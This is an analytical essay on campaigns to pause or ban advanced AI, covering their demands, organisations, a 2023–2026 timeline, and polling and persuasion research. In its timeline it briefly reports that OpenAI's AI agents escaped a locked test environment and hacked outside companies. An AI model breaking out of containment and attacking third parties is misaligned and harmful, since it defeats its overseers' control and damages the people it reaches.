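# Persuasion Strategy and Public Opinion in Campaigns to Restrict Advanced AI

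## What do campaigns to restrict AI ask for, and who runs them?

Campaigns to restrict advanced AI try to slow, pause or ban the development of the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. They took off in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model available. Some campaigners fear that companies will lose control of the AI they build, while others worry more about criminal misuse or jobs. The demand with the most famous supporters concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have said they intend to build it.

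Campaigns to restrict AI are unusual political campaigns. Polls find that most people already lean toward restriction, but the companies and investors on the other side have far more money. Since the summer of 2026, the two sides have also become harder to tell apart, because the heads of the largest AI companies now ask for a slower pace too.

### The range of demands

The mildest demand is that companies tell outsiders what they are doing. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Outside testing goes a step further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, place independent evaluators inside each company, and set speed limits so that AI does not take over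 the whole job of building its successors. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A conditional pause starts only if something goes wrong. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a version for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development, and the other developers stop related work once they hear of the failure. They analyse the capability, take precautions, and resume only under set conditions. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a version for governments, which would sign a treaty committing them to pause AI if AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, find its risks unacceptable.

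Other campaigners want the halt to start now. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a pause of at least six months. The activist group PauseAI sets no end date. In 2024 it demanded that developers stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later, it dropped the GPT-4 threshold and asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems (PauseAI, 2025). The group presumably had little choice, since several companies had already surpassed GPT-4 by then.

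The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) sketches how governments might enforce such a ban through an international body that would monitor AI development, forbid large training runs and restrict some AI research. Scher concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

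The words "pause" and "ban" are a poor guide to how strict a proposal is. PauseAI's "temporary" pause could last forever if nobody learns to build the systems safely. The institute's prohibition includes conditions for lifting it and covers only superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The trigger for a halt, the systems it would cover, and the conditions for ending it are more useful guides.

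### The organisations

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the protest wing of these campaigns, in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The site describes a network of volunteers in national chapters who demonstrate, lobby and try to educate the public. Elmore writes in *Pause World* that the group's goal is an international treaty, but leaves open what form the treaty or the pause should take. The group wants individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately, but it does not expect any country or company to hold back for long while its rivals continue.

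ControlAI, a nonprofit that started in Britain, campaigns by briefing lawmakers and getting members of the public to write to their representatives. It claims to have briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group with a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers and two debates in the House of Lords. These figures are all the group's own. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the British effort, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

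ControlAI asks for different things in different countries. The British version of its *Campaign Statement* calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. The Canadian version, which Canadian legislators have signed, goes much further and calls on Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI has since strengthened its British demand too. It drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament as a private member's bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out that such bills very rarely become law.

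The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe. It organised two of the open letters below, and in February 2026 it began Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy and tries to get scientists and officials to treat AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear war. It also writes a newsletter for nontechnical readers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, spent most of its history on the theory of making very capable AI safe. Its leaders now think nobody will manage that in time, and they urge governments and the public to support an international halt.

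The Seismic Foundation is a nonprofit that works more like a marketing agency. It sorts the public into audiences and looks for the worries that would make each one care about AI.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in 2025 to back election candidates of either party who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic has given it money. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Like Public First, it has received AI industry money, and its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national AI rules in place of separate state laws, and it spends against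 candidates who have championed state AI laws.

### From the six-month pause to the 2026 slowdown

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signers, eventually more than 31,000, called for a public, verifiable pause by every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. The companies kept training, and Amodei later wrote that a pause had "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

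On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to open up the discussion. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but no leader of Meta did. The statement contains no demand, which must have made it easier for chief executives to sign.

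The superintelligence statement, dated 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), calls for a prohibition. The first signers included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Tens of thousands of others have also signed.

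In 2026 the pressure began to come from inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the months before the next letter. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

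A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day. The letter had more than 1,300 by 4 August, when the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Anthropic's staff were heavily over-represented. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a tally that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

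The employees asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world ever needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi thought the wording was close to the best available trade-off between how much a letter says and who will sign it. Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, called it "softpedaling" and compared the signers to engineers who begin a report on a bridge that may be unsafe by praising how it improves commutes.

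Within weeks of the letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate on pace, calling this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026). On 9 September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in three steps: independent evaluators inside every company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). David Sacks, a former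 Trump official, suspected "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that the big companies shape to suit themselves.

This still falls short of what PauseAI wants. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models, but a company can keep developing a model without releasing it. Not all campaigners have welcomed their new allies. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signers, who object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while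 racing to build it first.

### Conversion, activation, salience and framing

A campaign can try to change several things about its audience, and some may cost much more to change than others. Suppose a town is arguing over whether to lower the speed limit outside a school.

Conversion means persuading someone who is opposed or undecided to become supportive. For example, a driver who thought a speed limit was a nuisance sees the accident figures and decides to support it. Activation means getting someone who already agrees to act. For example, a mother who has always wanted the speed limit goes to the council meeting because a neighbour rang to tell her the date.

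Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, whichever side they take. After a child is nearly hit at the school gate, residents who already favoured a lower speed limit may start to care about it more than about parking or bin collections, without anyone switching sides. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar surge of public attention to AI in September 2026, in the days after Coxon's resignation. That surge is not evidence that anyone changed their mind about AI.

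Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. For example, one leaflet might accurately describe a speed limit as protecting children, while another accurately describes it as adding two minutes to the drive to work.

These distinctions matter because the two sides of the AI dispute seem to need different strategies. If most people already want AI restricted, the campaigners can skip most of the conversion and spend their money on salience and activation, while Leading the Future and its allies have to change people's minds, keep the subject quiet, or win elections on other issues. Bad news about AI draws attention to the issue for free, and volunteers who already agree will write letters without pay. Legislators who side with the campaigners also have less to fear from voters.

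The campaigners' central claim is therefore that a campaign that agrees with the public needs less money for each result, whether a vote, a letter to a representative or a law, than a campaign that opposes the public. The strongest form of the claim is that this saving is large enough to cancel the industry's advantage in money. If the industry can spend ten times as much, campaigners who get twice as much from each dollar are still far behind.

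## What does the public already want, and how firmly?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI in the United States was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% said the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The centre surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

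The result may partly reflect the news, though. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic less than three weeks before, and the heads of the biggest AI companies had just called for a slowdown. Some of the people who answered "too fast" that week may answer differently when there is less news about AI.

### From "too fast" to "ban"

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to do something about it. The majority changes as poll questions get closer to what campaigners ask for, but it does not shrink steadily.

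In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, had asked about the tradeoff more directly in spring 2025. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question combined AI safety with data security, the 80% may include many people who want their data protected but have never thought about dangerous AI.

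The best-documented polling on a pause is old. In April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the polling firm YouGov asked three versions of a question about pausing some AI development. Between 58% and 61% were in favour, and between 19% and 23% were against. Rethink Priorities, a research group, suspected that the wording had raised support, because YouGov had told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a version that mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. It found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. One of YouGov's versions had also included an opposing view and still found 60% support, so the counter-argument alone probably does not explain the drop.

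In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals and AI, 63% of US adults supported banning AI smarter than humans. In a poll published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure includes both people who would accept superintelligence with good evidence of safety and people who would never accept it.

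Taken at face value, a ban on superintelligence is therefore at least as popular as a pause. The two proposals affect different things. A pause would delay the AI that companies are building now, which many people use and expect to benefit from as it improves. Most people never asked for superintelligence, and a ban would not take away anything they already have. That would also explain how Americans can tell CBS News they do not want to stop AI while telling other pollsters they want to prohibit its most powerful form. A campaign that quotes the 63% should not present it as support for halting AI in general.

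In these comparisons, more people favour restriction than oppose it under every wording. The polls come from different years, samples and pollsters, so small differences between them mean little.

### Who leans toward restriction?

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view. The Republican majority is thin, since the margin of error is larger for one party than for the whole sample, but it formed while a Republican president was arguing against a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. Members of both parties put similar weight on keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differ on the environment, which matters more to Democrats, and on economic growth and competition with China, which matter more to Republicans.

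Surveys conflict on whether men and women differ in their support for restricting AI. Rethink Priorities found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, though supporters outnumbered opponents in both groups. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, which found no significant difference between men and women in support for regulating AI. The results may differ because a halt divides men and women more than regulation does. But Rethink Priorities also found more support among women for a federal AI regulator, so the country or year of the survey may matter too.

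The evidence on age is even less consistent. The oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause in 2023, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation rises with age. Yet Ortutay and Sanders report that in September 2026 Americans under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) similarly describes Generation Z as more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it. Young people may have become more negative about AI since 2023, or they may dislike its pace without trusting regulators to fix it. Either way, campaigners should not assume that older people who have never used a chatbot are their natural supporters.

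Support for regulation also rises with income and education. But when Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between kinds of regulation, respondents with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Well-off people seem more likely to agree that AI needs rules but less willing to give up innovation for them. Lawmakers, their advisers and the journalists who write about them mostly come from this group.

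Britain leans the same way as the United States. The pollster Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for King's College London in June 2026, and 52% saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023. The share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. Opinion moved slowly, considering how much AI changed in those years. Some 42% said they deliberately limit their use of AI, so their caution at least affects what they do. Their most common reason, though, was privacy and data security, and many others preferred to keep working as they do now.

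Diego-Rosell (2026) reports for Gallup, in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, and that the high levels of worry are in Western countries. This is awkward for groups that want an international treaty, as are some of Lundgren and Tallberg's results. People in five of their seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but people in the two countries a treaty would need most did not. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference.

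### Would people give the same answer tomorrow?

A poll records how people answer a question once, but campaigners need to know whether they would give the same answer a month later, after hearing the other side, or if they had something to lose.

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, because agreeing is polite and takes less thought than objecting. Pollsters call this acquiescence or agreement bias, and they can test for it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 60% agree that the government should ban something and 55% agree that it should stay legal, neither number is reliable. Lundgren and Tallberg's measure of support for regulation is open to this bias because it is based on how far people agree or disagree that "AI requires regulation". The Sentience Institute's figure for a ban has the same weakness, since it also comes from agreement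 with a statement. AP-NORC's question is safer because it offers "too fast" and "too slow" side by side instead of a statement to agree with.

Many respondents may have no opinion until the pollster asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this concern in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, people switched sides between interviews seemingly at random. Converse concluded that only a minority held real opinions on those questions and that the rest were making up an answer to be helpful. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued instead that most people have a mixture of half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer from whichever ones come to mind first. On this view, their answers are not random, but the wording of the question or recent news can change them.

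AI seems especially prone to this problem because it is technical and most people had given it little thought before 2023. Polls from that year show the instability Zaller would expect. In January, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities used a plainer description and more answer options, and found 48%. Both polls also asked, in very similar words, about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two polls, which may explain part of the change, but it is unlikely to have made people both more optimistic about AI and more supportive of regulating it.

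Poll answers about extinction are even less reliable. YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, but its question gave no time frame. When Rethink Priorities gave one, only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. When people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that polls like its own might be collecting "pseudo-opinions".

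Support for the pause stayed between 51% and 61% across four wordings and two pollsters, while the general view of AI swung by almost 40 points. People seem to be fairly steady in wanting caution but very unsteady in their beliefs about AI, which is better for a campaign than the reverse.

### What if caution costs something?

People can easily support safety when a poll doesn't ask them to give anything up for it. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

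Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of made-up proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Each proposal for regulating AI put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents first read a balanced account of risks and benefits.

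Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, roughly 56% to 44%. The gap was about four times as large as for either of the other two features. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. The preference for safety holds when people are forced to choose between proposals, but other considerations can still outweigh it. Someone who prefers safety may pick an innovation proposal for its other features, so the 56% is not the share of people who prefer safety.

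The experiment still did not test the trade-off that campaigners would face. It covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not a halt to the most powerful models. "Innovation" is also an abstract thing to give up, and nobody told respondents that their pension fund would fall, that a medicine would arrive five years late, or that China would build the most powerful models first. Opponents of a pause will say all of these things, and no poll described here shows how many supporters would remain after hearing them.

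### What if the parties take sides?

People who lack a firm view on AI mostly can't yet borrow one from their party, as they can on most political issues. When the Pew Research Center asked in July 2026 whose AI policies people agreed with, 51% said neither party's. AP-NORC found in September that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

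In Zaller's theory, the public tends to move together when leaders of both parties agree or stay quiet. Once the leaders split, the people who follow politics most closely tend to follow their own side, and opinion divides. A bipartisan majority on AI might therefore reflect real agreement, or it might only mean that party leaders have not yet given their voters a position to follow.

The partisan split may have begun. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. In September 2026, the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast. The questions differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but they are what one would expect if Republicans were starting to adopt Trump's position.

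Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. They found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the EU's proposed rules were adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg, who asked about regulation in general and used hypothetical proposals, found that left-right ideology made no difference. The studies may differ because of their countries and methods, but it is also easier for people to agree that there should be rules than to agree on the specific rules a government has written.

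### The factory-farming comparison

Sceptics of AI polling often cite a 2017 Sentience Institute survey in which almost half of US adults supported a ban on factory farming, and nearly as many supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Almost all Americans eat meat, and most of it comes from factory farms. The sceptics argue that if people will tell a pollster they want to ban the source of their own food, then 60% support for a pause on AI is meaningless.

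Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University doubted the farming figures, repeated the slaughterhouse question with their own sample, and got almost the same result. But repeating the question would also have reproduced any flaw in its wording. Researchers who suspected that the original questions had inflated the numbers later ran further replications and found support close to 15%.

In November 2024, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms, and about 64% of voters in Denver rejected a measure to close the city's slaughterhouse. Local jobs were at stake in both places and opponents campaigned hard, so these results do not measure what Americans think of factory farming. They do show that a favourable national poll can be a poor guide to how people will vote on a ban that threatens local jobs and faces organised opposition.

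AI differs from farming in two ways that favour the campaigners. Most respondents eat meat several times a week, so a farming ban would affect them directly, while a pause on more powerful AI would leave them with the AI they already use. People may also be embarrassed to defend factory farming, since most know it has a bad name, but they have less reason to be embarrassed about liking AI. Rethink Priorities looked for hidden opinions by asking people to guess how many others thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18%, double the share who said so themselves. If anything, the gap suggests that people slightly understate their fears, though they may just be bad at guessing what others think.

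Support for an AI pause also held up better than support for the farming bans when the questions changed. More careful questions cut support for the bans from almost half to about 15%, while a more neutral question cut support for a pause from about 60% to 51%. That is a good reason to reject the strong version of the comparison, in which polls on AI measure nothing at all, but not a reason to expect 51% in a referendum. The neutral question mentioned that some leaders disagreed with a pause but did not spell out its drawbacks, and opponents had not spent any money on making people care about them.

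### Has the fear of losing control faded?

Two accounts of the Seismic Foundation's surveys disagree about whether public concern over humans losing control of AI has fallen. In one, the share of people concerned fell from 67% to 36% in two years. In the foundation's own paper, it held at about 60%. These results could not both come from asking similar samples the same question, so the 36% figure most likely comes from a different question.

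Surveys often ask people to pick their biggest worries from a list. People may pick a worry half as often because the list got longer or because they now worry more about jobs, even if just as many still have that worry. It is only a guess that this happened here, but the other polls fit the steady figure much better. In September 2026 most Americans told CBS News that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and about 8 in 10 told AP-NORC that human control should be a high priority for the government. The fall from 67% to 36% is not good evidence that the public has stopped worrying, because the two figures don't come from identical questions asked two years apart.

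### Where does AI rank among people's problems?

The campaigners' majority looks weakest on salience. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and may name more than one problem. This is a hard test because the question doesn't prompt them to think about AI.

Almost nobody names AI as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's (2026) July results, from telephone interviews with about 1,200 adults, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Less than half a percent named advances in computers and technology, as in every other month since January except April, when 1% did. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it might count someone who answered that AI would take their job under unemployment. But even if every answer in both categories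 was about AI, the total was below 4% in each of those months. A few more answers about AI could be under "other".

Those interviews came before attention to AI surged in September. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table shows that 31% of Americans still named an economic problem in September, compared with 28% in July. But Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, before Coxon resigned, so polls from just before the November elections are a better test of whether the surge moved AI up the list of problems Americans name.

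*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of US workers who fear that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. But a growing worry can still matter less to people than the price of groceries. Rethink Priorities found similarly low everyday concern in a 2023 poll, in which 72% of Americans said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, even though a majority supported a pause.

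Gallup's question might be too strict, since an issue can influence people's votes without being the country's biggest problem. AP-NORC (2025) asked a broader one in December 2025, letting people name up to five problems for the government to work on in 2026. Immigration came first, with 44%. AI did not make the top ten, in which taxes came last with 13%.

The midterm elections in November 2026 did not change the order of voters' priorities much. *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 48% of registered voters called the cost of living their top issue in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended the day before the vote. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's last pre-election ranking, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes,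 2026) cites an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. It also cites a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, so people can feel strongly about AI when it affects them locally.

Congressional staff have noticed that AI matters little to voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three percent named inflation and the cost of living. Six percent named AI or data centres, with hardly any difference between Democrats and Republicans. The survey came before the summer's incidents and the companies' call for a slowdown, so some staff may have changed their minds since. But a legislator whose advisers think this way has little reason to fear losing votes over AI, even if most of those voters would like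 it to slow down.

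## Is it cheaper to persuade people toward views they already hold?

A campaign cannot convert someone who already agrees with it. Even a popular campaign has to find converts among people who disagree or are undecided, and many of them will dislike its message as much as the majority dislikes the industry's. So it is not obvious that popularity makes converts cheaper to win.

Campaigners seldom put their claim in terms of cost. Their best line is from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder: "Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones." Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want, and that most Americans already want AI to change course. These claims about how politicians behave when voters are watching may well be right, but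 they don't address what it costs to change one person's mind. Political scientists have measured that cost many times on other issues.

### Why might agreement make persuasion cheaper?

In 1961 the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed social judgment theory, which offers one reason why it may be easier to persuade people toward views close to their own. They thought that each person has a "latitude of acceptance", a range of positions around their own that they can accept, and a "latitude of rejection", a range they find objectionable. A message inside the first range, or just beyond it, can pull people toward it. A message deep inside the second seems more extreme to them than it is, and they dismiss it or even move away from it. In an earlier study of a dispute over alcohol prohibition in Oklahoma, Hovland, Sherif and O. J. Harvey found that people whose views were close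 to a message thought it was fair, while people with distant views thought the same message was propaganda.

In this theory, persuasion depends on the distance between a person's views and the message, not on which side has the majority. A call to pause AI is close to the views of a worried parent who has never thought about a pause, and very far from those of an investor in OpenAI. The theory predicts that a campaign can persuade people like the parent with little effort, but almost no one like the investor.

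The other reason is motivated reasoning. People want to be right, but they also want to reach certain conclusions, and when that desire is stronger they look for faults in unwelcome evidence. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) explains that in some situations this can shrink the effect of a message, erase it or reverse it. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and concluded that both groups had become surer of their original view. If that were normal, Leading the Future would be paying to make its opponents surer of their views every time one of its advertisements reached someone who wanted AI restricted.

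### Do people resist arguments they dislike?

People are mostly no easier to persuade toward views they already hold. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*, from a large set of randomised experiments, that people on both sides of an issue move in the direction of the information they receive, and by similar amounts, so they still disagree afterwards. A typical article or video shifts opinion by about five percentage points. None of the experiments in the book, including a better-designed repeat of the death-penalty study, found any group moving away from the evidence.

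In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul calling for a flat income tax, while a control group read nothing. The experiment included 860 people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. On a seven-point scale of support for a flat tax, the article moved Republicans in the online group by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among the professionals, it moved Republicans by 0.52 and Democrats by 0.29.

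Republicans and Democrats moved less in parallel than the book's title suggests. Republicans liked the flat tax more to begin with, and they moved about twice as far as Democrats in both the professional and online groups. Coppock considers the differences mild. The gap could easily be chance among the professionals, but it probably isn't in the online group. Ten days later, the online Republicans had kept 80% of their shift and the online Democrats 58%. The article also identified Paul as a Republican, so party loyalty may explain part of the gap. Even if it doesn't, the larger shift doesn't show that a friendly audience is easier to convert, because someone who goes from five to six on a seven-point scale has become a firmer supporter without changing sides.

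Two later studies looked more directly at people who disagreed. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against each participant's own position in two experiments, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. Each experiment had about 1,800 participants, and the messages moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring the argument to the person, or holding a conversation instead of sending one message, added little. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign advertisements and chatbots on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The effects on people who had opposed the message beforehand were similar to those in the whole sample.

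People can be persuaded by an argument and still hate it. In the 2019 draft of his book, Coppock imagines an uncle who argues for a border wall at Thanksgiving. His niece likes him much less afterwards, but she becomes slightly more willing to spend money on other kinds of border security. Campaigners who judge an opponent's advertisement by the angry replies under it may therefore underestimate how persuasive it is.

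Group cues, as Coppock calls them, are one big exception. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican support usually rises and Democratic support falls. A message that mainly tells people which side their party is on can therefore push the two parties' supporters apart. Few people yet trust either party on AI, and while that lasts, arguments about it should work on supporters of both. If the parties take firm positions, an advertisement that features a party leader could lose as many people as it wins.

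### How much does a real campaign persuade?

Survey experiments overstate persuasion because participants have to watch the message and answer questions immediately afterwards. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) instead combines 40 earlier field experiments on real campaigns with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. In the new studies, voters first filled in a long online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a political pitch or a placebo script, and those who answered the door took another survey later.

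Campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in a general election. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months changed about one vote in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. They think most voters can already decide from the party label and have heard whatever else they care to know from the news. Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain the result, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia primary the year before.

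Persuasion did work in some elections. In ballot measures, where no party label appears beside the choices, contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points. In primaries the average was 4.5 points, but the margin of error included zero. Campaigns could also persuade some voters in general elections if they first ran experiments to find out who responded. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman's 2017 summary for campaigners. In their longer paper, they are more cautious about these gains, which come from a weaker kind of study and could be due to chance.

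It would therefore be much easier to change voters' minds about a ballot measure on AI than about a race for Congress. This both helps and hurts the popular side, because its opponents can change minds more easily too.

Advertising has small effects almost everywhere. In a study published in 2020, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on about 34,000 people. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attacks and positive messages, so the small average did not come from large effects on some voters cancelling out opposite effects on others.

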